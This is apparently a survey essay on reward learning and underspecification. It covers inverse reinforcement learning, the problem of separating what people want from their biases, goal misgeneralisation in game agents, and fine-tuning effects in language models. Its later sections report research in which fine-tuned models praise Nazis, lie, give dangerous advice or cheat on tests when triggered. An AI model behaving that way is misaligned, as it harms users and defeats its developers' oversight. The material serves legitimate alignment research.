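Errors about the discount factor or about where actions lead are much more dangerous. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance is small exactly when someone who optimises one reward can't lose much as judged by the other. They prove that if the learner is even slightly wrong about the discount factor or about where actions lead, none of the three models can guarantee a distance below 0.5. The same holds for any other model that shares the ambiguities in the table.

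They also prove that small errors in the observed behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward. Suppose she cares very little which room she is in, and staying in A is worth only 0.001. With β = 1, she would stay there about 50.05% of the time, and a tiny error in measuring that frequency could make her seem to prefer B.

These are worst-case results, and some are more worrying than others. The proof about small errors in behaviour depends on agents who are almost indifferent, as Skalse and Abate point out, and a learner could exclude such agents by setting a minimum size for rewards. The result about discounting is harder to dismiss, because researchers often choose a discount factor for convenience, with little evidence about the one a person really uses. It is less clear how much this matters in a typical case, since a learner with good reason to think the rewards are moderate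 may avoid the extreme examples.

People may not have a fixed discount factor. Many experiments suggest that they discount *hyperbolically*, giving a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt) for some constant k. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of someone deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising a step later has a reward of −16, and the benefits a step after that have a reward of 30. With k = 1, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so she joins. Once she is a member, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she goes home without exercising.

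Discounting by a constant factor is the only kind that never produces such reversals. With other kinds, it isn't obvious which policy is best, because her plan when she joins conflicts with her preference once she is a member. Skalse and Abate prove that the behaviour of agents who discount in these other ways doesn't generally contain enough information to identify the optimal policy, even in the environment where the learner observed them.

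### Keeping every reward that fits

Most methods pick one reward from those that fit and treat it as the true one. Since 2021, researchers have increasingly tried to recover the whole *feasible set*, which is the version space for rewards and contains every reward under which the demonstrator's behaviour is rational.

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) prove in *Reward Compatibility* that, without further assumptions, no learner can estimate the set efficiently when there are very many states. They propose checking particular rewards instead, by calculating how far the demonstrator's policy would fall short of the best possible policy if that reward were hers. In the two-room example, her policy of staying in A would fall short by 9 if the reward were 1 for staying in B, so that reward explains her behaviour poorly. Their algorithm can do this in some very large environments, where the amount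 of data it needs depends on the number of features that describe the rewards, not on the number of states. But a small shortfall is weak evidence that a reward is hers, because the shaped reward and the all-zero reward have no shortfall.

In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) look for a safe way to act while several rewards remain possible. For each option, they calculate the greatest loss it could cause under any reward in the feasible set, then choose the option with the smallest such loss.

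Suppose an assistant has narrowed the possibilities to the true and shaped rewards in the first table, and must act in A after the switch there has broken. If it always stays, it loses nothing under the true reward but 80 under the shaped one. If it always presses the switch, it loses 10 under the true reward and nothing under the shaped one. The cautious choice is to press the switch eight times out of nine, which limits the average loss to about 8.9 under either reward. This favours pressing because staying when the shaped reward is right loses more than pressing when the true reward is right.

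The person in the room gets only about a ninth of the reward she could have had, but the calculation is still useful because it lets the assistant find out beforehand that it knows too little. Lazzati and Metelli call this smallest guaranteed loss the *uninformativeness* of the evidence for a particular use. In the original rooms it would be zero, because both rewards recommend the same policy. The same demonstrations can therefore be sufficient for one use and nearly useless for another, and a learner can find out which before it acts. However, the calculation can be difficult, and their efficient algorithm covers only judging how much better one policy is than another.

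More demonstrations of the same kind improve only part of the learner's estimate of the reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study rewards that are weighted sums of known features. They prove that the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n after n demonstrations, so quadrupling the demonstrations halves the error. But their measure of error ignores differences in reward that don't affect behaviour, so the result doesn't help to distinguish the true reward from the shaped one.

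Demonstrations from different people can shrink the feasible set, even if none of them is an expert. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) start with an upper limit on how far each person falls short of optimal behaviour. They keep only the rewards consistent with every limit, so adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set.

A demonstrator who does things that earlier ones did not is especially informative. Suppose earlier demonstrators have together used 50 combinations of state and action, and one candidate reward function assigns equal positive reward to those 50 and zero to all others. A newcomer who spends a fifth of her time on other combinations would get a fifth less reward than she could. If the learner knows that she comes closer to optimal than that, it can reject the candidate. Kim and colleagues prove that, with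 enough variety among the demonstrators, this process can recover the rewards that fit a perfect expert, even though the learner never sees one. Their experiments in simple grids and in training language models were consistent with the theory.

A reward that values everything equally still fits all the demonstrators, so Kim and colleagues need a further rule for choosing among the rewards that remain. The method also depends on the limits being correct, because a learner that overestimates how well someone performs may discard the true reward. The learner cannot detect this mistake by checking whether any reward fits, because the reward that values everything equally always does.

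## Inferring the goals of a demonstrator with unknown biases

The Boltzmann model allows for random slips, but people also make mistakes that follow a pattern. Suppose the finance manager approves slightly over-budget claims every Friday afternoon. She may be tired and overlook the excess, or she may like to be generous before the weekend. After enough Fridays, a learner that expects only random slips will conclude that she wants to be generous.

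Assuming a particular bias is risky too. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses it. She has underestimated the work, as people often do. A learner that wrongly assumes she overvalues short-term pleasure might infer that she enjoys writing late at night, and delete her draft so that she can write it again.

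### Any reward fits any policy

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by her reward function R and her *planner* p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all her rationality and biases. A learner sees only the resulting policy π and has to find a planner and a reward function for which p(R) = π. To isolate this problem, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner knows π perfectly, so it can predict what she will do in every state.

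Even then, every reward function fits the behaviour. Take any reward R, and let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward it receives, so that p(R) = π. The person who stays in room A and switches from room B might really want to be in B, and have a planner that always gets this wrong. Watching a rational agent in several environments removed most of the ambiguity about her rewards, but it doesn't help here, because the planner could return whatever the person does in each environment.

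An assistant can't protect itself by acting cautiously either. The *regret* of a policy under a reward is the amount by which it falls short of the best policy for that reward. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proves that, for any policy, some reward produces at least half the largest possible regret. To see why, take the reward R with the widest gap between its best policy, worth M, and its worst, worth m. If the assistant's policy is worth v under R, its regret is M − v. Under −R, the worst policy becomes the best, so the assistant's regret is v − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, the largest possible regret, so at least one of them must be half of that or more.

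*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example with two states, where the assistant doesn't know which state it should value. The assistant can do no better than alternate between them forever, which loses half the attainable value whichever state is the right one.

This bound covers every possible reward, including absurd ones, so it is no more surprising than the no-free-lunch theorems. Learners usually get round those theorems by preferring simple hypotheses. Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that a preference for simplicity doesn't help here.

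### Three absurd explanations that are almost as short as possible

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that produces both the planner and the reward. They then construct three explanations that fit any policy:

| Planner | Reward | What it implies about her |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: follows her actual policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She wants nothing |
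| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Everything she does is exactly what she wants |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Everything she does is the opposite of what she wants |

An assistant that accepted the greedy explanation would copy everything the manager does, including the Friday approvals. If it accepted the anti-greedy explanation, it would avoid doing anything she does. In the two rooms, it would go to B and stay there.

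All three are nearly as short as any explanation can be:

1. Start with the shortest program for any planner and reward that fit her behaviour.
2. Apply the planner to the reward. This takes one short instruction and gives her policy.
3. Build the absurd explanation from the policy. For the greedy one, the reward is "1 if the policy does this, otherwise 0", and the planner is a loop that finds the action with the highest reward.

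If these extra instructions take at most c bits, each absurd explanation is at most c bits longer than the shortest explanation of any kind.

A similar method reverses any explanation. Given a planner p, let −p be the planner that treats every reward as p would treat its negative. Then −p with the reward −R produces the same policy as p with R, because the minus signs cancel. If the manager wants to protect the firm's money and is fairly good at it, the reversed explanation is that she wants to waste the money and is consistently bad at wasting it. Reversing twice restores the original, so neither explanation can be more than c bits longer than the other. But an assistant that accepted the reversed explanation would try to waste the money she wants to protect.

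The proof assumes a programming language in which these operations are short. In the reviews published by NIPS (2018), a machine-learning conference, a referee of a draft objected that the constant c could be large, which would weaken the result because a great many programs could be within c bits of the shortest. But the operations need little more than a loop, a comparison and a minus sign, so c is probably small in any ordinary language.

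Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. If running time counts as well as length, the indifferent explanation still does well, because it takes about as long to run as the policy. Limiting the complexity of only the reward or only the planner doesn't help either, because each absurd explanation has one trivial part.

### Whether the true explanation could still be the shortest

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the true explanation is longer than the absurd ones. They give arguments for this but do not prove it.

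They point out that a reasonable explanation has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The absurd explanations contain no such detail, because they imply that a person is never wrong or always wrong. People and cultures also disagree about what counts as irrational, and an argument can change a person's judgement. Any particular explanation therefore contains information about the person giving it as well as the person it describes. People have studied rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to separate wants from biases.

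All these observations could be true and the conjecture still false. Suppose the shortest way to generate the manager's behaviour is to write down what she wants and how she plans, and then calculate what she does. Each absurd explanation includes her policy, so its shortest version would contain that calculation, including her real planner and reward. The absurd explanations would then be slightly longer than the true one, however complex the true one is, and a learner that tried explanations from shortest to longest would reach the true one first.

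The argument for the conjecture may also prove too much, because similar reasoning applies to physics. Physicists explain the history of the universe by initial conditions and laws that turn them into later events. An absurd explanation could have empty initial conditions and the single law "this exact history happens", or it could put the whole history in the initial conditions and have laws that do nothing. Both are only slightly longer than the shortest explanation, and the true laws are also complicated and not yet fully known. Yet few people would conclude that simplicity is no guide to the laws of physics.

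One answer is that the same physical law applies repeatedly. Every moment of history gives another example of it turning one state of the world into the next, whereas the learner sees the manager's planner applied to only one reward function, her own. This is a better answer than saying that physicists only want to predict events, which the absurd versions do perfectly. Physicists also want to know what would have happened in other circumstances, and a law that merely lists actual events doesn't cover those. It is also doubtful that a brain contains anything that corresponds to a planner and a reward. If it doesn't, the shortest program for her behaviour might describe her neurons without dividing into those two parts.

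The comparison with physics weakens the case for the conjecture, but simplicity still can't reliably identify the true explanation, because the result about reversed explanations doesn't depend on the conjecture. Even if the true explanation is the shortest, its reverse is at most c bits longer, and such a small difference can depend on the programming language. Engineers, for instance, often describe an agent as minimising a cost instead of maximising a reward. In a language designed for costs, the simplest planner minimises, and a learner that mistook the cost for a reward would get every preference backwards.

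*Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* responds to a reader called Veedrac, who objects that a minus sign in a formula shows little about real people. Veedrac compares preferences to temperature. We can assign higher numbers to hotter things or to colder ones, but which of two things is hotter is still a fact. The essay answers that a person's preferences are an interpretation of her, not facts about her, and that people make this interpretation instinctively because they understand each other through empathy. Veedrac may be right that there is a fact about what she likes, but a learner that has only her behaviour and a preference for short programs can't discover it, because it can't tell whether a higher number means she likes something more or less.

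### Assumptions that behaviour can't supply

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that learners need assumptions about what people want or how well they plan that no amount of observed behaviour could establish. They call these *normative assumptions* and compare the need for them to Hume's argument that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is". People must already share such assumptions, since they often agree about when someone else is acting irrationally.

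Some of these assumptions are modest. Assuming that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want, for instance, rules out the reversed explanation of a fairly competent manager's behaviour. Excluding every absurd explanation is harder. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three in the table, but not a mixture that is indifferent in some states and greedy in others.

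How many assumptions a learner needs is an open question. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, describes an optimistic scenario in which a few labelled examples, such as "this effect of an irrelevant number is a bias", are enough. Once the learner has a rough idea of what a preference is, it can learn more from psychology papers and novels. Without that idea, the learner can only treat a psychology paper as more behaviour, showing that somebody wrote those words.

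In the pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases are too entangled to separate with a few examples. Someone who pays more for chocolate because they saw an irrelevant number behaves much like someone who has a taste for it, and the brain seems to reuse part of its machinery for disgust in moral judgements about purity. The learner then forms categories that fit the labelled examples but misclassify other cases. It again faces the problem of recovering an intended rule, in this case the rule that separates preferences from biases. If the manager labels her Friday approvals as mistakes, the learner still has to guess whether the label also applies to a generous decision late on a Tuesday.

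In a comment on Armstrong's essay, Sammy Martin suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. If the manager disagrees on Monday with her Friday decisions, her preferences probably haven't changed, so a bias must have affected one of the two judgements. The disagreement is useful evidence for the learner, but it doesn't show which judgement to trust. People may approve of strict decisions because strictness sounds responsible, so trusting Monday's judgement is another normative assumption, though a plausible one.

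### Learning the biases from data

Shah and colleagues tested whether a learner could infer a demonstrator's biases without being told them. Their simulated demonstrators moved around small grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some looked only a few steps ahead, some gave in to nearby temptations, and others misjudged the risk of slipping into a neighbouring square. The learner used a neural network as an adjustable planner and assumed that each demonstrator planned in the same way on every grid.

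That assumption isn't enough, because a planner that always minimises reward also works in the same way everywhere. In one version of the experiment, Shah and colleagues therefore gave the learner the true rewards for 7,000 grids, which it used to learn the planner. In another, they gave it no rewards, but its planner started as an imitation of a perfectly rational one and was then adjusted to fit the demonstrator. They measured how much of the possible reward an agent would get by planning perfectly with the inferred rewards.

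| What the learner assumed | Average share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| The demonstrator is optimal | 67% |
| The demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational | 80% |
| Same planner everywhere, with some known rewards | 90% |
| Same planner everywhere, starting near rational | 86% |
| Same planner everywhere, and nothing else | 3% |

The last result is what we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Although the rewards this learner inferred from observing an optimal demonstrator were almost worthless, it predicted her moves on grids with new walls correctly 72% of the time, compared with 64% for the version that started near rational.

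The neural network was a fairly inaccurate planner. With an optimal demonstrator, a learner that planned exactly obtained 98% of the possible reward, while the learned planners obtained about 87%. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the biases. That seems too pessimistic, because the exact method averaged only 72% across all 12 demonstrators and did very badly with some of the noisy ones. A more serious limitation is that real people may have different biases in different kinds of task, so a planner learned from one kind may be wrong for another.

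### Looking inside the demonstrator

Armstrong and Mindermann also consider a learner that can examine how a person makes decisions. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds two particular cards, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, so they show their cards and the player with the better hand wins the money.

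Alice may call because she wants the money and has calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may call because she is attracted to Bob, wants to flatter him by letting him win, and has judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two rewards are exact opposites in this situation, but both lead her to call.

If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to see whether she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half, or estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. But this works only if the variable called "chance of winning" really represents that chance. A brain has no labelled variables, and if we deleted the labels from the program, we would have to decide which part represented a belief and which a desire. That decision also needs normative assumptions. Preferences may not even correspond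 to a separate part of the brain, and an observer might have to infer them from many parts at once.

*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's Research Agenda v0.9* describes a later proposal by Armstrong that starts from people's simple preferences for one thing over another, each tied to the mental model the person was using at the time, and combines them into a single utility function. The learner still has to identify those mental models, so it faces the same difficulty as an observer reading unlabelled code.

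### People who are unsure what they value

Behaviour can leave values undetermined even when a person has no biases. Suppose the manager doesn't know whether an expense policy should ultimately save money or treat staff fairly. She thinks there is a 60% chance that saving money is what matters and a 40% chance that fairness is, and she chooses the policy with the best expected result. Her colleague has no such doubts and values both, with a weight of 60% on saving money and 40% on fairness. If they measure the two values on the same scales, they will make the same decision about every claim.

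The difference matters if an assistant finds a convincing argument that only fairness counts. It should then aim only for fairness when helping the manager, but keep balancing the two when helping her colleague, because he was never uncertain.

The ambiguity is easiest to resolve if the manager and her colleague can learn more about their values. The manager has a reason to read moral philosophy or ask for advice, while her colleague doesn't, so the assistant could tell them apart by watching what they try to find out. It could also show each of them the argument and see whether they change their decisions. But the ambiguity remains if the assistant has only a file of past claims from a period when neither could learn anything new about their values.

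### Mistaking means for ends

A learner can also badly misjudge the goals of a rational person who knows exactly what she wants. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may prefer the taste, or she may dislike vegetables and eat them for her health. An assistant should cook more vegetables for her in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) proves that even a slight confusion between means and ends can lead to the worst possible behaviour.

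Their proof uses an environment with three states. An ordinary state has reward 0, a means has reward −1, and an end has a large reward, say 500. An agent that tries to leave the ordinary state reaches the means only occasionally, say once in 100 steps. From the means, it can move directly to the end, which returns it to the ordinary state. It can also stay in the ordinary state or at the means indefinitely. The best policy is always to move on, which earns an average of about 4.9 per step. The worst is to go to the means and stay there, which earns −1 per step.

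The means has a high long-run value because the end is only one step away. Suppose the learned reward is a mixture of 95% true reward and 5% long-run value, adjusted so that the ordinary state still scores 0. Staying at the means then scores about 23.5 per step, while always moving on scores about 5.1 because the agent spends nearly all its time in the ordinary state. An agent that maximises the learned reward therefore stays at the means for ever, which is the worst policy under the true reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens with any fixed proportion of long-run value, however small, if the end is rewarding enough and the means is hard enough to reach.

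This kind of mixture can easily arise when people teach a learner by choosing between pairs of short clips of behaviour. The usual method assumes that they choose the clip with the higher total reward. If they also consider where each clip is leading, the learner will treat a promising position as a reward in itself. The learned reward equals the long-run value plus a constant when every clip is a single step, both clips in each pair start from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states. The people in this model have no biases, and the learner goes wrong because its assumption about how they choose is false.

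The learner would do better to credit increases in long-run value than to credit being in a valuable state. This would be a form of potential shaping, so an agent would gain nothing by staying in a state that is only a means to its goal.

Marklund and colleagues find a similar failure in an earlier experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player has to use a ladder to get a key and complete the level, but an agent trained on a learned reward stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Completing the level ends the game, whereas the agent could keep collecting the learned reward by staying there. Their theorem covers only the three-state example, but they expect the problem to arise more generally when the most rewarding states are hard to revisit and the agent can easily remain in promising but unrewarding states.

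Researchers can try to correct the learner's model of how people choose or to change how people express their choices. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) take the second approach in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They run studies to test whether they can influence people to express their preferences in the way a learner assumes.

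## Working out what a training objective leaves open

Instead of inferring anyone's goals, developers often write down a score, called the *training objective*, and train a model to improve it. For the expense assistant, the score could be the share of past claims on which the assistant's decision matches the manager's. Agreement with the manager may be the right thing to measure, but during training developers can measure it only on the claims in the file. Two rules that agree on all those claims get the same score, however much they differ on other claims.

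### The receipt and the stamp

Suppose the post room stamps every claim that arrives with a receipt, and no others, and the manager ignores the stamp. In her file, "receipt attached and within budget" and "stamped and within budget" give the same decision every time. So do two other rules, one requiring both the receipt and the stamp and one requiring either. Ten million more claims from the same post room would not rule out any of these four rules. But if the firm closes the post room, an assistant that requires the stamp will reject every claim.

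Now suppose the post room makes slips, so that 0.1% of claims are within budget and have only one of the two. (Slips on over-budget claims don't help distinguish the rules, because all four reject those claims.) The probability that a file of 1,000 random claims contains no within-budget slips is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. With 5,000 claims, it falls to 0.7%.

One separating claim distinguishes "receipt" from "stamp", but it won't eliminate all three wrong rules. If the manager approves a claim with a receipt and no stamp, "receipt or stamp" still fits. If she rejects a stamped claim with no receipt, "receipt and stamp" still fits. If the two kinds of slip are equally common, there is an 84% chance that 5,000 claims include both.

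Even then, the assistant may not learn from them. A model that follows the stamp matches the manager on 99.9% of claims, and a developer who sees that score may well stop training. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) divide a trained model's shortfall into three parts, which arise because the network may be unable to compute the best rule, the data are only a sample, and training stops before it finds the best weights. They argue that all three parts are above zero in practice, so a trained model almost never does exactly what its objective rewards. They are surely right, but the size of the shortfall doesn't show which claims the model gets wrong. An error rate of 0.1% could come from scattered mistakes or from mistakes on every claim that lacks a stamp.

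### Agents that learned the wrong goal

In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, so getting the coin and going right earned the same reward. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

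Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*. The agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal that matched the intended one only in training. They consider this potentially more dangerous than a loss of skill, because a competent agent with the wrong goal can do more harm than an incompetent one.

A simple score can make the failure look like partial success, because an agent can run into a coin by accident. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have scored slightly higher only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

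Other experiments by Langosco and colleagues show which goals an agent tends to pick when several fit its training. They trained one agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had given more weight to colour than to shape. They trained another agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, rewarding it only for opening chests. In mazes where keys outnumbered chests, it usually collected every key before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. Like the learners that confuse means with ends, it had come to value keys for their own sake.

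More varied training levels helped. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of levels, the agent was much more likely to seek it out. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent that had seen the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could find it in the rest of the level too. The amount of variation needed depends on the task. In a maze where the cheese was always somewhere near the top right corner, the agent kept relying on location until that region was quite large.

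*CoinRun* reports that an agent trained with a different algorithm, ACE, did learn to seek the coin. The agent kept learning in the new levels, where it received no reward. It could learn there that the coin and the right-hand end were now in different places, but not which of the two had earned the reward, so its preference for the coin must have come from the algorithm.

### The same training, different models

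The CoinRun agent made the same wrong choice each time Langosco and colleagues trained it. In other systems, the choice seems to depend on chance. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 on the same photographs. The copies differed only in their *random seed*, the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the network's starting weights.

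On ordinary test photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The average fell because pixelated photographs are harder, but the wider spread shows that the copies had learned different rules. A copy's score on ordinary photographs barely predicted its score on pixelated ones.

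The copies also disagreed with each other more often on unfamiliar photographs. Across 113 kinds of object, two copies gave different answers for about 25% of ordinary photographs, but 51% of photographs showing the objects in unusual positions and settings. D'Amour and colleagues found a similar problem in a system that detects eye disease caused by diabetes. Ten copies varied more on images from a type of camera that was not in the training data than on the standard test images.

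D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many models that do equally well on new data from the same source. They distinguish this from cases in which the wrong rule scores better on the training data than the intended one. In one such case, a skin lesion classifier came to rely on the surgical ink doctors had used to mark suspicious lesions. Because the ink reflected the doctors' judgement, a model that ignored it would have scored worse. The stamp would be a similar case if the post room checked each receipt for forgery before stamping the claim. Training with a different seed can produce the intended rule when the rules score equally well, but it can't be expected to when the intended rule scores lower.

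### Training on the cases that separate two goals

The obvious remedy is to include more cases that separate the intended goal from the alternatives. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied how many such cases are needed. In one of their games, a mouse is rewarded for reaching cheese in a maze. The cheese is nearly always in the top left corner, so going to the corner works almost as well as looking for the cheese. Levels with the cheese elsewhere separate the two goals.

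The objective in ordinary training is the average reward over the training levels. Suppose the total reward in a level is between 0 and 1, and a share α of the levels separate the goals. A mouse that always goes to the corner then loses at most α on average. If training accepts any policy within ε of the best, and α is no greater than ε, training can return this mouse. The same applies to the assistant that follows the stamp, with α = 0.1%.

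Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider a different objective, based on regret, which is how far the mouse falls short of the best policy. An adversary picks the levels where regret is highest, and the mouse trains on those. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary keeps choosing levels with the cheese away from the corner, however rare they were at first. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a mouse within ε of the best result against a perfect adversary is also within ε of optimal on every mix of levels in the collection.

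They tested this in three games, varying the share of separating levels in training from 0.001% to 10%. Ordinary training led to the wrong goal until the share reached about 10% in two of the games and 1% in the third. In the game with the cheese in the corner, all the regret-based methods succeeded at 1%. The strongest of them worked well in all three games at every share tested.

That method solved each maze exactly to find out how well the mouse could have done, an advantage few real systems would have. A version that had to estimate this from the mouse's own attempts did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests. The methods also needed a way to find levels that separated the goals. If there were none at the start, the adversary could succeed only if it could create one by editing a level, for instance by moving the cheese.

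All these methods assume that the reward is correct in the separating levels. For the expense assistant, that would mean showing the manager strange claims and getting reliable decisions on them. This is a harder version of asking her about inputs on which candidate programs disagree, because someone must first be able to produce a claim with a receipt and no stamp.

### The same answers in a different context

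In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that a language model can learn a much broader rule than its training examples seem to contain. They fine-tuned (further trained) models on answers to programming requests. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the three sets of examples. In the first, users ask for ordinary code and the assistant gives them code with security flaws, without a warning. The second set answers the same requests with secure code. The third has the same flawed answers as the first, but the users ask for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security course.

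Models trained on the first set praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues named this *emergent misalignment*. The other two sets didn't have this effect in their tests. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, but other models show it too. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) repeated the experiment with four families of models, and alignment scores fell in all four.

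Both "write insecure code" and "harm the user" fit the first set of examples. When the user has asked for flawed code, the answer has an innocent explanation, so the examples offer less support for the harmful rule. The answers in the first and third sets were the same, so what the models learned from them must have depended on the requests.

The innocent explanation didn't fully remove the harmful rule. When Dubiński and colleagues asked everyday questions to GPT-4.1 models trained on the educational examples, the models gave almost no misaligned answers. But when a question came with a note saying it was for a class and had a legitimate purpose, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with or without the note. The effect was much weaker in GPT-4o, at 0.3%.

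Adding good examples can leave the same kind of gap. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 80% of them harmless and 20% fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard test questions. But when they changed a user's complaint about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. The harmless recipes ruled out "always harm the user", but "harm the user when fish or the sea comes up" still fitted every example.

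### Explaining a pattern away

If context affects which rule a model learns, developers can try to choose the context. In *inoculation prompting*, they add to the training examples an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then use the model without that instruction. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (*Inoculation Prompting*, 2025) trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When trained without an added instruction, the model learned both behaviours. When each example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered in English but still often used capitals.

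The method also worked on the insecure code. With "You are a malicious, evil assistant" at the start of every example, the model still learned to write insecure code but showed almost no emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, so the model can learn it with less change to its general behaviour. An instruction with similar wording but no mention of the flaws in the code did not prevent the misalignment.

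An experiment in *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) closely resembles the problem with the stamp. The researchers trained a model to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, reviews that mentioned the ambiance always scored 3 or 4, and the others scored 2 or less. The test data had the opposite pattern. The model did much better on the test when the training examples included an instruction to give higher scores to reviews that mentioned ambiance. The best wording recovered most of the accuracy lost to the misleading pattern. Instructions about an irrelevant subject, such as shoe size, did much worse.

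For the expense assistant, the equivalent would be a note on every training claim saying that a stamp counts as a receipt. The assistant could then learn to accept stamps only when the note is present. But the firm would write such a note only if somebody already suspected that the assistant might learn to rely on stamps. A vaguer note may sometimes be enough, since Tan and colleagues protected a model against a hidden trigger by mentioning only "an unusual token".

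The unwanted rule may also remain in the model, triggered by the instruction. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two models cheated on a test almost every time when given the instruction and hardly ever without it. Dubiński and colleagues found that other instructions could also bring the unwanted behaviour back. Models trained on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction gave misaligned answers when told "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", although that instruction had no such effect on the original model. The wording of the training instruction can matter too, since Wichers and colleagues made one much less effective by changing "Behave as if" to "Respond as if".

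*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that Anthropic has nonetheless used the method in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. It also reports that inoculation only partly protects against cheating in reinforcement learning, and that other researchers attribute part of its effect to having any fixed instruction in training. The presence of a fixed instruction can't be the whole explanation, because irrelevant instructions did much worse in the 2025 experiments.

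### What breaks ties in a neural network

When rules score equally, the choice between them has to come from the network and the way it learns. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, measured which functions networks prefer when inputs and outputs are yes/no, as in the expense policies. They repeatedly gave a network random weights and recorded which function it computed. Some functions turned up far more often than others, and these frequencies form the network's *prior*, its preference among functions before training.

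Given this prior and how well each function fits the examples, Bayes' rule predicts what a trained network will compute. The predictions were accurate for networks trained in the usual way, so a large part of the inductive bias was present before training began.

The prior strongly favours simple functions. Louis (2021), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, a talk on earlier results, described an exponentially strong bias towards functions of low Kolmogorov complexity. A weaker bias would be outweighed by the number of complicated functions that fit, because the number of functions also grows exponentially with their complexity.

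Training itself may add to the preference, because developers commonly use *weight decay*, which shrinks a network's weights a little at every step. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves that smaller weights correspond to shorter programs in transformers that apply the same layer repeatedly and store each weight with fixed precision. If the shortest program for a function has K bits, the smallest total weight that can compute it, in suitable units, is about K/log₂K when K is large.

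The proof works by counting non-zero weights. Recording the position of each of N such weights takes about log₂N bits, so a program of about N·log₂N bits can describe the whole network. Conversely, Musat shows how to store a program in the positions of the non-zero weights at nearly the same rate. By this formula, a million-bit program needs about 63,000 non-zero weights.

The theorem covers only the smallest network that computes a function, which ordinary training may never find. It is also of little help in understanding the choice between two short policies, because the formula is accurate only as a ratio for very complex functions.

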